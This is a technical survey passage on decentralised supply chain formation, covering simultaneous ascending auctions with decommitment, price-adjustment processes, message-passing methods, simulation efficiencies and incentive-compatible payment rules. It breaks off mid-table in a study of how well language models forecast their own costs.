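### Cancelling contracts after the auctions close

The waste comes from contracts for useless inputs, so one remedy is to cancel them. Walsh and Wellman add a decommitment phase after the auctions stop and call the result SAMP-SB-D. Each inactive producer may cancel its contracts for inputs it would have to pay for. Any supplier that loses its sale this way also becomes inactive and may cancel its own input contracts, and so on up the chain.

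After this phase no agent makes a loss, and the agents that did not cancel are in approximate equilibrium among themselves. In the lemon example, Bob cancels his order and total surplus rises from 4.50 to 7.50, but not to 8.50, because the auctions have closed and the cook can no longer buy the lemon. Alice, who expected to earn 1, earns nothing, though she did nothing wrong. The phase also can't build a chain that the auctions missed. In the metalwork network, with the car worth 12 and steps of 0.01, it cancels every contract, which raises the surplus only to zero when 2 was available.

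The job shop in that network would have had a firm order at about 3.5 and then lost it, and a real job shop might have turned away other work in the meantime. Decommitment shifts the risk of a dead end from the producer that overbid to its suppliers. Someone also has to check that only producers in dead ends cancel, or a producer could escape any contract it disliked. Walsh and Wellman expect producers to bid more aggressively once they can't lose money, and suggest a penalty for cancelling, perhaps paid to the supplier that loses its sale. The penalty would discourage frivolous cancellation but still let a producer out of an expensive dead end.

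### Slow runs and a network that defeats the auctions

The auctions are guaranteed to stop, but not within any particular time. Walsh and Wellman construct a network in which the number of bids can double with every stage. At each stage, two producers use the same good to make two different parts, and a third producer combines the parts. When the price of the good changes, the third producer may learn the new price of one part before the other and update its offer twice. Each of those updates can set off two more at the next stage. The third producer in stage 3 may bid eight times, and the one in stage 20 over a million times. These counts don't depend on the value of the final good. The doubling would not happen if all messages were synchronized.

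Most of these bids have no effect because they come from producers that are not selling anything. Once no consumer or active producer wants to change an offer, the prices and the allocation are final, so the auctions can stop even if idle producers are still revising their offers. Walsh and Wellman prove that consumers and active producers reach this point after a number of bids at most polynomial in the size of the network and the highest consumer value.

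That bound depends on the value itself, not on the number of digits needed to write it. A consumer with a value of 12 may have to make 1,200 raises of 0.01, and one with a value of a million may have to make 100 million. This is to be expected, because finding even one feasible chain is NP-complete, and auctions that always found one with few bids would solve a problem that has no known fast solution. Walsh and Wellman report that they can construct networks in which the auctions find a chain only if the consumer's value is exponentially large, although much smaller values were enough in many of their simulated networks.

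For polytrees, they prove that some value is always high enough. Their proof gives a value that suffices:

(γ + (2δb + δs) × n) × n + δb

Here n is the number of producers, and γ is the larger of two amounts: the total own cost of the chain that would serve the consumer, and the highest value in any other consumer's bid. In the lamp network, n is 5 and γ is 6, so with steps of 0.01 a reader who valued the lamp at 30.76 would be sure to get one. That value is well above the actual cost of 6, and a reader with a lower value may well get a lamp too. The theorem does not rule out dead ends.

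Outside polytrees, the auctions may fail however high the consumer's value is. Walsh and Wellman give an example called NO-CONVERGE, in which two producers, a7 and a8, compete to sell the same intermediate good. Only a8 can be part of a complete chain. To make the good, a7 needs two units of a raw input, while a8 needs two units of another good that always costs at least 20 more than that input. So a8 must always ask at least 40 more than twice the price of the raw input, while a7 asks only twice that price plus a small margin for the bid step. A higher consumer value can push up the price of the raw input, but this raises both offers equally, so a7 keeps winning. The auctions can succeed only if δb is at least 40, δs is zero, and messages happen to arrive in certain orders.

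*Using min-sum loopy belief propagation for decentralised supply chain formation* (2012), a doctoral thesis at Aston University, replaces the auctions with a method in which agents repeatedly send their possible partners estimates of what each arrangement would cost. In tests with factory capacities and multi-unit exchanges, the method matched or outperformed an extended version of the leading earlier method. It also easily handled single participants changing or leaving during the process, and its performance declined gradually as the number of such changes grew.

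### Prices that can fall as well as rise

SAMP-SB commits agents to their offers while prices are still moving. An alternative is to find the prices first, without commitments, and let prices move both up and down. Finster and colleagues analyse two such processes for trading networks.

In the first, a central clock displays the prices. Each round it picks one agent at random, and the agent reports which trades it would choose at the current prices. For each trade the agent turns down, the clock moves the price one step in the agent's favour, down if the agent is the buyer and up if it is the seller. The other prices stay the same. If both sides refuse a trade, the movements cancel out on average. If only the seller refuses, the price tends to rise. Each price therefore moves on average in the direction of excess demand, though any single round may move it the wrong way.

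The theorem for a fixed step ε rests on these assumptions:

- All values and costs are whole numbers, ε is 1 divided by a whole number, and the starting prices are multiples of ε.
- Agents report their best choices honestly, without trying to influence later prices.
- Either every agent has a finite value for every set of trades, or every agent's preferences are fully substitutable.

Let d(t) be the distance after t rounds between the current prices and the nearest prices that minimise the sum of H(a, p) over all agents, which are the equilibrium prices whenever an equilibrium exists. Then for every R > 0 and every t,

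Pr(d(t) > Rε) ≤ (1 − κ)^t × exp(λ(d(0)/ε − R)) + C × exp(−λR).

The constants λ and C are positive, and κ is between 0 and 1. They depend on the numbers of agents and trades, the largest number of trades that any agent has, and how steeply the sum of surpluses rises as prices move away from those that minimize it. The first term on the right is the error from the starting prices, and it shrinks with every round. The second remains because a fixed step keeps the prices fluctuating. Halving the step roughly halves this remaining error and doubles the time needed to get close. If steps shrink as 1/√t and all values are finite, the distance tends to zero with probability 1.

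Prices can jitter even when they start at equilibrium. Suppose a buyer would pay 3 for one of two items, each with its own seller and a cost of 2. Both prices start at 2, and the step is 0.5. The buyer takes the first item and turns down the second, so the second price drops to 1.5. If the clock picks the buyer again, the buyer now prefers the second item, and the first price drops too. The sellers then refuse to sell at 1.5 and push both prices back up to 2. The clock has no test for equilibrium, and somebody must still decide when to stop it and who trades with whom.

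The lemonade squeezers meet the assumptions. The assembler in the metalwork network does not, because its preferences are not fully substitutable, and its value for selling a car without its inputs is minus infinity, so the finite case does not apply either. Replacing minus infinity with a very large fine for failing to deliver, which no agent would risk at ordinary prices, would make the theorem apply. Since equilibrium prices exist when the car is worth 20, the clock would then get close to them.

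Without an equilibrium, the clock still brings prices close to the minimum, but those prices may support no plan. Finster and colleagues give an example with two trades between one buyer and one seller. The buyer would pay 3 for either item or for both, and the seller has a cost of 4 whether it sells one or both. The best plan is not to trade, but no prices support it, because each item must cost at least 3 to keep the buyer out and the two together must cost at most 4 to keep the seller out. The clock settles near 2 for each item. The relaxation's prices of 3.5, 5.5 and 12 for the metalwork network with a car worth 12 also support no plan.

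The second process has no clock, and buyers and sellers make separate offers, as in Lock and colleagues. At each turn, an agent is chosen at random from those with something new to respond to. It matches the partners' offers it wants to accept and moves one step away from the ones it rejects. The process ends when nobody has anything new to respond to. Under the same assumptions as for the clock, Finster and colleagues prove that offers get close to equilibrium prices with high probability whenever such prices exist, with an error proportional to the step size.

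Whether the agents ever stop negotiating depends partly on how densely the network is connected. A network is k-sparse if any part of it with two or more agents can be split in two by removing at most k trades. Lock and colleagues proved that the process ends with probability 1 in 2-sparse networks if preferences are fully substitutable and offers stay within bounds. Finster and colleagues extend this result to 3-sparse networks. The lemonade chain with three pickers, three squeezers and three drinkers just qualifies as 3-sparse, because each picker can deal with only three squeezers and removing those three trades cuts the picker off. A chain with four agents at each stage does not qualify.

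The limit of three can't be raised. Finster and colleagues construct a market with one buyer, one seller and four possible trades between them, in which the offers can cycle through four states forever. The best plan yields a surplus of 1, but the trades agreed in two of the states yield nothing, so on average half the surplus is lost, however small the step. The process does end, on any network and for any order of responses, if all values are finite and every agent's cost for each sale is independent of what it buys. But these conditions exclude every producer that needs an input.

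## How close the auctions come to the optimum in simulations

The auctions are guaranteed to reach an approximate equilibrium only in trees and one-input networks. Walsh and Wellman used simulations to study other networks. They ran the auctions on small networks with random costs and measured efficiency, which is the total surplus of the outcome divided by the maximum possible surplus.

### Six small networks

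SIMPLE has two rival chains, each with two producers, that lead to a single consumer. TWO-CONS has two consumers but can serve only one of them at a time. MANY-CONS is a polytree that can serve several consumers at once. UNBALANCED has several producers with complementary inputs, BIGGER has many feasible chains, and GREEDY-BAD is the network on which Contract Net fails.

Walsh and Wellman drew each producer's own cost uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They fixed each consumer's value just high enough that a profitable chain for that consumer alone would exist in 90% of draws (1.216 in SIMPLE). They discarded draws in which the best plan was worth nothing, and set both bid steps to 0.01.

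SIMPLE and MANY-CONS are polytrees, so they always have equilibrium prices. For UNBALANCED, TWO-CONS and GREEDY-BAD, Walsh and Wellman kept drawing costs until they had 100 instances with equilibrium prices and 100 without. They could not generate any instances of BIGGER that lacked equilibrium prices. They used 100 instances each of MANY-CONS and BIGGER, and 3,220 of SIMPLE.

| Network | Equilibrium prices exist | Runs ending in approximate equilibrium | Mean efficiency | With decommitment | Producers' share, with decommitment |
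|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | yes | 100% | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| BIGGER | yes | 96% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| MANY-CONS | yes | 17% | 0.120 | 0.996 | 0.359 |
| UNBALANCED | yes | 88% | 0.867 | 0.990 | 0.082 |
| UNBALANCED | no | 0% | −20.080 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| TWO-CONS | yes | 83% | 0.733 | 0.986 | 0.464 |
| TWO-CONS | no | 2% | 0.268 | 0.686 | 0.555 |
| GREEDY-BAD | yes | 75% | −5.320 | 0.990 | 0.137 |
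| GREEDY-BAD | no | 0% | −18.230 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Runs that ended in an approximate equilibrium averaged at least 0.997 of the optimal value in every network, much better than the theoretical bound guarantees. For SIMPLE, the bound on the loss is 0.07, made up of 0.01 for each of the four producers, two inputs and one consumer. If the better chain costs 0.897, the best plan yields 1.216 − 0.897 = 0.319, so the bound allows a loss of more than a fifth of that value.

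About ten of the 3,220 SIMPLE runs formed no chain. SIMPLE is a tree, so the bound applies, and the surplus available in those runs was at most 0.07.

### Averages far below zero

Efficiency falls below zero when producers in dead ends waste more than the rest of the network gains. It can fall far below zero when the best plan would gain little. Suppose the car in the metalwork network is worth 10.10 and the bid steps are 0.01. The best plan gains 0.10, but no equilibrium prices exist, so the auctions end with a dead end and no car. If the only waste is the job shop's cost of 1, efficiency is −1/0.10 = −10.

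Such thin margins turn up regularly in the simulations, because Walsh and Wellman chose consumer values at which one draw in ten is not profitable. A few bad draws can then dominate an average, so the averages without decommitment are a poor guide to a typical run. In GREEDY-BAD with equilibrium prices, 75 of the 100 runs were optimal and only four had negative efficiency, yet the mean is −5.32, so those four must add up to about −600. A t-test failed to separate the two GREEDY-BAD cases (p = 0.14), which Walsh and Wellman attribute to one instance with a very large negative efficiency.

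### Missing prices and dead ends

Decommitment removes the waste caused by dead ends, so the remaining losses come from failing to form a chain or forming the wrong one. When equilibrium prices exist, these losses are small, and mean efficiency with decommitment is at least 0.986 in every network. Without equilibrium prices, the auctions formed no chain in any of the 200 runs on UNBALANCED and GREEDY-BAD. Efficiency was negative in all 200, and decommitment only raised it to zero. In TWO-CONS the auctions usually formed a chain, but in 95 of 100 runs it was worse than the best one.

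Equilibrium prices always exist in MANY-CONS, but 83 of 100 runs ended with a dead end, where the auctions had sold some producers inputs they could not use. With decommitment, 98 runs were optimal, so the auctions had nearly always found the right chains.

MANY-CONS has several consumers, so the guarantee for trees doesn't cover it. Walsh and Wellman report the dead ends without tracing one, but the lamp network, another polytree with more than one consumer, shows how they can arise. Suppose the reader values the lamp at 7.50 instead of 15. The best plan then gives a shade to the photographer, for a surplus of 4 − 2 = 2, since a lamp would yield only 1.50. The lamp maker doesn't know this, so it offers a lamp at about 6, the reader accepts, and it starts bidding for both inputs. It wins a base at 3, but the photographer bids the shade above 3.50. This pushes the price of the lamp above 7.50,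 and the reader drops out. The lamp maker can't withdraw its offer for the base, so total surplus is 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, an efficiency of −0.5. With decommitment, the lamp maker cancels the base and the outcome is optimal.

In the simulated networks, the auctions lose surplus when no equilibrium prices exist, and decommitment (cancelling contracts) can't recover it. Even when equilibrium prices exist, dead ends are common if several consumers compete for the same inputs, but decommitment recovers nearly all of the surplus lost to them.

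The instances with and without equilibrium prices also differ in their costs and probably in how much surplus was available, so comparing them doesn't fully isolate the effect of missing equilibrium prices. In the metalwork network, for example, equilibrium prices are missing only when a whole car yields a surplus of less than 3. These differences could exaggerate the negative averages, but they can't explain why the auctions formed no chain in 200 runs. Walsh and Wellman also don't report how many draws they needed to collect the instances without equilibrium prices, so a designer can't tell from the table how often to expect the problem.

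### What the producers earn

The producers in SIMPLE earned nothing, like those in the single-path lemonade chain. But with decommitment, producers received 46 per cent of the available surplus in TWO-CONS when equilibrium prices existed, and 36 per cent in MANY-CONS. Like the job shop, they earned it by selling a scarce input that rival buyers wanted.

Without decommitment, the producers in MANY-CONS lost an amount equal to 52 per cent of the available surplus. The consumers' share, calculated as efficiency minus the producers' share, is 0.637 in MANY-CONS with or without decommitment, and it is also almost the same either way in UNBALANCED and TWO-CONS. Consumers keep their purchases in both cases, so producers bear the whole loss from dead ends.

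### How far the results reach

The simulations covered six small networks, the largest with 33 agents, and used one distribution of costs and one bid step. Every agent followed the bidding rules, although Walsh and Wellman think honest bidding is least plausible in small networks, where a single agent can affect the outcome.

Winsper and Chli (2011), in *Decentralized Supply Chain Formation using Max-Sum Loopy Belief Propagation*, repeated the experiment with their own version of the auctions and fresh random costs. For MANY-CONS, they got a mean efficiency of 0.174 without decommitment and 1.000 with it, close to the original 0.120 and 0.996. The result for UNBALANCED without equilibrium prices was less stable. They got −4.224 without decommitment, whereas Walsh and Wellman got −20.080. With decommitment they got 0.066, still close to zero.

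### Estimates instead of public prices

Winsper and Chli compared the auctions with their own method, in which possible trading partners exchange estimates, as in the 2012 Aston thesis. Their method adapts loopy belief propagation, a technique for finding the most likely combination of states in a network of linked variables.

The method drops the goods from the network and links every agent directly to each possible supplier and customer. Each agent has a list of states, such as "idle" or "buy from P1 and sell to C1". Being active costs a producer its own cost plus a fixed profit margin, and being served costs a consumer minus its value. Two linked agents' states are compatible if they agree on whether the two trade. In each round, agent u sends its neighbour v one number for every state y that v could be in:

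message from u to v about y = the minimum, over u's states x compatible with y, of (u's cost for x + what u's other neighbours last reported about x)

For each of its states, an agent adds its own cost to the messages about that state, and it prefers the state with the lowest total. The rounds end when these preferences stop changing, or after 250 rounds.

In one instance of SIMPLE, P1 makes an input at a cost of 0.362, and P3 turns it into the final good for a further 0.535. The rival chain of P2 and P4 costs 1.473, and the consumer values the good at 1.216. P1 reports to P3 that buying from it costs 0.362, and P3 reports to the consumer that buying from it costs 0.897. The consumer's cost minus its value is 0.897 − 1.216 = −0.319 if it buys from P3, 0.257 if it buys from P4 and 0 if it buys nothing, so it chooses P3, the lowest of the three. These forward messages resemble Contract Net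 quotes, but no agent signs a contract while messages are still being exchanged, and messages also carry the consumer's value back to P3 and P1.

The method always finds the surplus-optimal allocation if the links between agents form no loops. In a loop, an agent's own estimate can come back to it through its neighbours, and the agent then counts the same cost twice. Winsper and Chli tested the method on Walsh and Wellman's networks and several harder ones, with 100 instances per case.

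| Network | Equilibrium prices exist | Belief propagation | Auctions | Auctions with decommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANY-CONS | yes | 1.000 | 0.174 | 1.000 |
| TWO-CONS | yes | 0.998 | 0.719 | 0.963 |
| TWO-CONS | no | 1.000 | 0.215 | 0.543 |
| UNBALANCED | yes | 0.988 | 0.951 | 0.996 |
| UNBALANCED | no | 0.944 | −4.224 | 0.066 |
| GREEDY-BAD | no | 1.000 | −3.316 | 0.047 |
| BIGGER | yes | 0.941 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
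| HARDER | yes | 0.734 | −0.691 | 0.684 |
| HARDER | no | 0.192 | −2.664 | 0.006 |
| HUGE | yes | 0.646 | 0.908 | 0.911 |
| MANY-ALTS, four tiers | yes | 0.910 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Belief propagation improves most clearly on the auctions in instances without equilibrium prices. In GREEDY-BAD, it found the optimum in all 100 such instances, while the auctions with decommitment formed no chain in 96 of them. Winsper and Chli attribute this to GREEDY-BAD having no loops, but that can't be right, because a network without loops always has equilibrium prices. Belief propagation had no guarantee of finding the optimum there.

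Belief propagation did badly in HARDER, a larger relative of GREEDY-BAD with only one feasible chain, and in HUGE, which has six tiers of producers and many loops. In HUGE it found the optimum in 1 of 100 runs, while the auctions found it in 63. MANY-ALTS resembles a commodity market, with 12 producers in each tier who can all trade with everyone in the next. That kind of competition is easy for auctions, which needed about 180 bids, but belief propagation sent 11,504 messages and still failed in 9 of 100 runs. In MANY-CONS belief propagation had the advantage, using 399 messages while the auctions used 2,620 bids.

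Payments are based on the estimates. Each active producer receives its own cost, its margin and what it paid for inputs, so P3 would get 0.897 and the consumer would keep 0.319. These payments are not anonymous, since two producers of the same good can receive different amounts. Winsper and Chli concede that a producer could gain by overstating its cost, until a cheaper chain replaces it.

### Smaller messages and larger networks

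A producer with 12 possible suppliers and 12 possible customers has 144 active states, and it must exchange numbers about them with each partner. The count grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *A Scalable Message-Passing Algorithm for Supply Chain Formation*, by Penya-Alba, Cerquides and colleagues, replaced these states with separate yes-or-no decisions, one for each possible trade and one for being active, so partners exchange a single number per trade. This also protects privacy, because under the original method a supplier could learn from a customer's messages who its rivals were.

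On Walsh and Wellman's networks, the new version, RB-LBP, produced the same average surplus as the original. On random networks with 50 goods and 40 to 500 participants, it used up to 100,000 times less memory and found chains up to twice as valuable. But its results fell further below the optimum as the networks grew.

*Approximate algorithms for decentralized Supply Chain Formation* (Penya-Alba, 2014) traces this to the direct links between agents. If two sellers and two buyers trade one good, linking every seller to every buyer creates a loop even though the task dependency network has none. *Exploiting Max-Sum for the Decentralized Assembly of High-Valued Supply Chains* (Penya-Alba, Cerquides and colleagues, 2014) presents CHAINME, a follow-up method that removes these loops by bringing back a mediator for each good, much like Walsh and Wellman's auctions.

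Each CHAINME participant sends one number to the mediator of a good. It computes this number by adding the latest messages from the mediators of its other goods to its value, or to minus its own cost. For a buyer, the number is the most it could pay for the good, and for a seller, it is minus the least it could accept. The mediator ranks the buyers and sellers, works out how many units should trade, and finds the range of prices at which that many would trade. It reports the top of the range to sellers who should trade and the bottom to sellers who should not, and does the reverse for buyers.

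In the lemonade chain, the messages settle on the equilibrium price ranges, 6 to 7 for lemons and 9 to 11 for juice. Ann compares her cost of 6 with a price of 7 and picks, while Abe compares his cost of 7 with a price of 6 and stays out. Neither faces a tie, whereas Ann would if the lemon price were exactly 6.

With complementary inputs, the method works in the metalwork network if the car is worth 20, and the price range for metalwork settles at 4 to 11. If the car is worth 12, there are no equilibrium prices, and the messages never settle when all agents update together. The most the assembler can pay for metalwork cycles through 3, 4, 4, 3, and T1's figure cycles through 3, 3, 4, 4. Both oscillate around 3.5, the price from the linear relaxation, and no car gets built.

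Penya-Alba and colleagues compared CHAINME with RB-LBP and with the auctions plus decommitment on networks of 50 goods, with 100 instances for each number of participants. With 500 participants, CHAINME found the optimum in more than 70 per cent of instances, and the other two almost never did. However, the auctions' median surplus was only slightly lower than CHAINME's, so they usually came close to the optimum without reaching it. Their main weakness was the amount of bidding, which took at least a thousand times as much bandwidth as CHAINME and up to 10,000 times as many rounds.

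The auctions always stop, though, whereas CHAINME's messages converged in only a little over 70 per cent of the largest instances, and RB-LBP's never did. Penya-Alba and colleagues did not separate instances with equilibrium prices from those without. They tested mainly large networks, arguing that all three methods are nearly optimal on Walsh and Wellman's small ones. But the auctions are not nearly optimal on those small networks when equilibrium prices don't exist, so the large tests don't show how CHAINME performs in the cases where the auctions do worst.

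CHAINME also has no payment rule. Setting each price at the middle of its CHAINME price range can make a producer lose money when its inputs are complementary. With the car worth 20, the ranges are 4 to 11 for metalwork, 6 to 13 for a transmission and 13 to 20 for the car. At the midpoints of 7.5, 9.5 and 16.5, the assembler would lose 3.5 by building the car that CHAINME assigns to it.

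## Agents that bid strategically or misjudge their costs

In a competitive equilibrium, every agent takes prices as given and ignores the effect of its own offers on them. The job shop in the metalwork network can gain more by raising its ask. With the car worth 20, the equilibrium price of metalwork can be anywhere from 4 to 11. If the job shop offers its slot at its true cost of 1 and bids rise in small steps, the auctions settle near 4, where T1 drops out, and the job shop gains about 3. If it asks 10.50 instead, the assembler pays that, buys a transmission from T2 for 6, adds its own cost of 3 and offers the car at 19.50. The consumer still buys, the best chain still forms, and the job shop gains 9.50.

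The job shop is taking a risk, because the limit of 11 depends on the consumer's value and the costs of T2 and the assembler, and it sees none of these. If it asks 11.50, the car costs at least 20.50 and the surplus of 10 is lost. In Walsh and Wellman's SAMP-SB auctions, the job shop could not lower its offer after learning that it had asked too much.

If two agents both ask for more than their costs, they can prevent a chain from forming even when the consumer could afford either increase alone. In the lemonade chain with one agent at each stage, SAMP-SB gives the drinker the whole surplus, so both producers have a motive to ask for more. If each adds 5 to its cost, the juice comes to 14, more than the drinker's value of 12, and nobody makes any.

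### How rivals limit the gain from holding out

A second job shop with the same cost still leaves room for overbidding. The best chain now runs through T1 and uses both units of metalwork, so no idle shop can undercut either one. Each can ask up to 4, the price at which building the car with T2's transmission would cost the same. With a third job shop, one of the three is always idle and willing to work for 1, so the equilibrium price is exactly 1 and a shop that asks for more loses its sale.

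In general, a seller can raise its price only to that of the next-best alternative. Ann, whose cost of picking lemons is 6, can ask up to 7 before Abe replaces her. With a thousand pickers whose costs run evenly from 0 to 10, the next picker costs only about 0.01 more, so Ann loses almost nothing by treating the price as fixed. Babaioff and Nisan cite studies of auctions that set one price between the last accepted buy and sell offers. These auctions perform reasonably well when strategic bidders know how values are distributed, although some surplus is still lost.

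A supply chain has this protection only at stages where many agents compete. If there is only one squeezer, it can still bid strategically, even when there are a thousand pickers and a thousand drinkers.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit

A different payment rule can make honest reporting each agent's best choice. Babaioff and Nisan prove that, if losers pay nothing, a rule has this property exactly when two conditions hold. A winning agent must still win if it improves its bid, and it must pay (or receive) its threshold, the bid at which it would switch from losing to winning.

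Setting payments at the threshold removes the incentive to bid dishonestly. An agent's payment can't depend on which winning bid it makes, or it would choose the one with the best payment. Suppose a buyer's threshold is 5. If winners paid 7, a buyer with a value of 6 would lose money by bidding honestly. If winners paid 3, a buyer with a value of 4 would gain by bidding above 5.

Suppose one job shop has a cost of 1 and one customer values its slot at 11. An auction that always finds the best allocation makes the trade whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost, so the customer's threshold is 1 and the job shop's is 11. Under the rule, the customer pays 1 and the job shop receives 11. Someone else has to supply the missing 10, which is the entire gain from the trade.

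Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no clever redesign removes this problem. When a buyer's value and a seller's cost are private and either could turn out to be the larger, no mechanism can have all of these properties:

- agents do best by reporting honestly;
- nobody loses by taking part;
- trade happens exactly when it creates a surplus;
- the mechanism needs no outside money.

Their theorem holds even if honesty only has to be each side's best choice on average, given its beliefs about the other. It does depend on the condition about private information. If everybody knew that metalwork never costs more than 3 and is never worth less than 4 to its buyer, a fixed price of 3.50 would meet every requirement on the list.

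A designer must therefore give something up, and the lemonade chain shows what two of the choices cost.

### Paying for honesty in the lemonade chain

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule preserves truthful bidding and the best allocation, but it may pay out more than it collects. Each agent's gain equals how much its presence raises the total surplus. The best plan makes two glasses, for a surplus of 10.

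| Agent | Best surplus without this agent | Agent's gain | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, picker (cost 3) | 6 | 4 | receives 7 |
| Ann, picker (cost 6) | 9 | 1 | receives 7 |
| Bob, squeezer (cost 1) | 6 | 4 | receives 5 |
| Barb, squeezer (cost 3) | 8 | 2 | receives 5 |
| Chris, drinker (value 12) | 7 | 3 | pays 9 |
| Carol, drinker (value 11) | 8 | 2 | pays 9 |

The market pays 7 + 5 = 12 for each glass and receives 9, so it loses 3 per glass and 6 in all. The gains in the table add up to 16, although the chain creates only 10, because the rule counts some gains more than once. For example, the second glass disappears if either Barb or Carol leaves, so the rule credits each of them with the full 2 that the glass adds.

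The payments also give each group its best equilibrium price. In equilibrium, lemons can cost 6 to 7, squeezing 3 to 5, and juice 9 to 11. Pickers get 7, squeezers get 5, and drinkers pay 9. No single set of prices gives all three groups their best price, so the subsidy makes up the difference.

The deficit can be much larger when agents depend on one another more closely. In the metalwork network with the car worth 20, no car gets built unless the job shop, T2, the assembler and the consumer all take part, so VCG gives each of the four a gain of 10. The market collects 10 from the consumer and pays the job shop 11, T2 16 and the assembler 13, which is a subsidy of 30 for a chain that creates a surplus of 10. T2's transmission could sell for at most 9.50 in equilibrium.

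Trade reduction gives up a little surplus instead. It finds the best plan, cancels the least valuable trade, and uses the bids of the dropped agents as prices for the rest. In the lemonade chain it cancels the second glass, so Alice receives Ann's bid of 6, Bob receives Barb's bid of 3, and Chris pays Carol's bid of 11.

| Rule | Glasses | Picker gets | Squeezer gets | Drinker pays | Total surplus | Money left in the market |
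|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 2 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 10 | −6 |
| Trade reduction | 1 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 2 |

Agents can safely bid their true costs because a winner's own bid never sets its payment. If Ann claimed a cost of 2 to get ahead of Alice, she would win, but she would receive Alice's bid of 3 for work that costs her 6. The market also can't run a deficit. The cancelled glass was worth making, so Carol's bid of 11 covers Ann's 6 and Barb's 3, leaving a surplus of 2 on each remaining glass.

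If the best plan has l trades, trade reduction keeps at least a share (l − 1)/l of the surplus, because it cancels the least valuable trade. This guarantees half the surplus for two glasses and 99 per cent for a hundred. The lemonade chain, with two glasses, actually keeps 80 per cent.

Babaioff and Nisan show that the servers in their chain can compute both sets of payments from the running totals they already exchange. The choice of rule matters, because an earlier rule by McAfee can lead the servers to choose different quantities. Under that rule, each server tries a price halfway between the first excluded seller and the first excluded buyer, and cancels a trade only if either trader in the last included pair rejects it. In the lemonade chain, the juice server would try (13 + 7)/2 = 10, which both sides accept, so it would make two glasses. The lemon server would try (7 + 1)/2 = 4, which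 Ann rejects, so it would sell only one lemon.

They also propose choosing between the two rules at random, with all the servers sharing the result. For the nine lemonade bids, using trade reduction with probability 3/4 would make the market break even on average, with an expected surplus of 8.5. But somebody must set the odds before the bids arrive, based on how costs and values usually vary, or agents could influence the odds.

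Babaioff and Nisan simulated single markets with random values, averaging 100 runs for each. With 25 buyers and 25 sellers, every rule kept more than 99 per cent of the available surplus. With 50 buyers and 5 sellers, trade reduction and McAfee's rule kept about 5 per cent less than a randomized rule with odds set to break even. So ensuring honest bids sacrifices a negligible amount of surplus in markets with many buyers and sellers, but a noticeable amount where one side is scarce, which is also where agents have the most to gain from lying.

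### Producers with several inputs

*Incentive-Compatible, Budget-Balanced, yet Highly Efficient Auctions for Supply Chain Formation* (Babaioff and Walsh, 2004) extends trade reduction to producers that need several inputs, or several units of one input. Its example is a larger lemonade industry that also sells plain juice. A juice squeezer needs lemons from two pickers, and a lemonade maker needs both juice and sugar.

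The auction finds the best plan and then cancels one customer of each kind, along with everyone working for that customer. In the example, dropping one juice drinker and one lemonade drinker also removes a lemonade maker, two squeezers, two sugar makers and four pickers. The best plan is worth 7.90 and the reduced plan 4.70, an efficiency of 0.59. The guaranteed share is again (T − 1)/T, where T is now the smallest number of trades for any kind of customer. In the example, the guaranteed share is one half.

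Payments must be set more carefully than in a straight chain. In one example, an agent with a true value of 13 does not belong in the best plan, because the inputs it needs are worth more elsewhere, but it would enter the plan if it bid above 20. If it paid only 7, the bid of the dropped rival in its own group, it could bid 21, win, and gain 6. The auction therefore charges each winner the larger of its VCG payment and the dropped rival's bid. In this example, the agent would pay its VCG payment of 20.

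This auction is guaranteed not to lose money, and its bound on lost surplus holds, only if each good has a single recipe that all its producers share. Otherwise the dropped producers may not match the dropped customers, and in one example the market collects 34 and pays out 39. The metalwork network has two recipes for a transmission, so these guarantees don't cover it. It also has a single consumer, so trade reduction would cancel the only car. Babaioff and Walsh show that if the best plan serves only one customer of some kind, no voluntary, unsubsidised auction that gives agents a reason to bid honestly can guarantee any share of the surplus.

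Agents can also lie about their recipes. Suppose only one consumer wants a particular good alone, so trade reduction always drops that consumer. The consumer might win by claiming to want that good together with another, which would put it in a larger group. Babaioff and Walsh propose converting the reported bundles before running the auction so that such lies bring no advantage.

### All-or-nothing bids

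If producers are willing to give up separate prices, a single auction can accept offers for whole steps of production. *Combinatorial auctions for supply chain formation* (Walsh, Wellman and Ygge, 2000) takes this approach. The assembler's bid would cover a transmission and metalwork as inputs and a car as output, and would ask for 3 on top of the cost of the inputs. The auctioneer accepts or rejects the whole bid, so no producer can end up with only some of its inputs or without a buyer for its output. This prevents the dead ends that caused most of the losses in the SAMP-SB simulations.

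Such an auction does not need equilibrium prices either. When the car is worth 12, the metalwork network has no equilibrium prices, and simultaneous auctions with small price steps produce no car. A solver given all five bids compares the possible plans and picks the chain through T2, for a surplus of 2.

The auctioneer has to choose the best set of bids. This problem is NP-hard, as is finding any feasible chain, although Babaioff and Walsh point to evidence that commercial integer programming software handles this kind of problem well. The auctioneer also has to see every agent's offer, which Walsh and Wellman designed their separate auctions to avoid.

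Agents that make all-or-nothing bids may still be tempted to overstate their costs. With the car worth 12, the job shop could ask 2 instead of 1 and still be part of the best plan, and so could T2 if it asked 7. But the chain's surplus is only 2, so if the assembler also asked 4 instead of 3, no car would be built. According to Babaioff and Walsh, this auction never runs at a loss or makes a participant worse off, but its designers could work out the best bidding strategies only for restricted kinds of network.

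### When agents don't know their own costs

An agent can also distort the outcome by accident, as Boris would in the lemonade chain if he mistook his cost of 6 for 2 and displaced Barb.

The damage from such mistakes has a limit. Let X be the best plan according to what agents believe and Y the plan that is really best. Judged by the beliefs, X is at least as good as Y. Correcting a belief changes the comparison only if the agent is active in one plan and idle in the other, since otherwise the correction affects both plans equally. So

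true surplus of Y − true surplus of X ≤ the sum of the errors of the agents that are active in only one of the two plans.

In Boris's case, he and Barb are the only such agents. His error is 4 and hers is 0, so the loss can be at most 4. The actual loss is 3.

The bound is reassuring for a factory that misjudges its costs by a few per cent, but AI agents that take on tasks for payment can be much further off. A language model's cost depends on how many tokens (the small pieces of text it reads and writes) it uses before it finishes, and it may not succeed at all. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether such models can forecast their token use or their chance of success.

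Fradkin and Krishnan gave six models 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests that check the fix. Given the description of each bug, each model estimated its chance of fixing it in one attempt and the number of tokens it would need. Fradkin and Krishnan then compared these estimates with the results of actual attempts.

| Model | Stated chance | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
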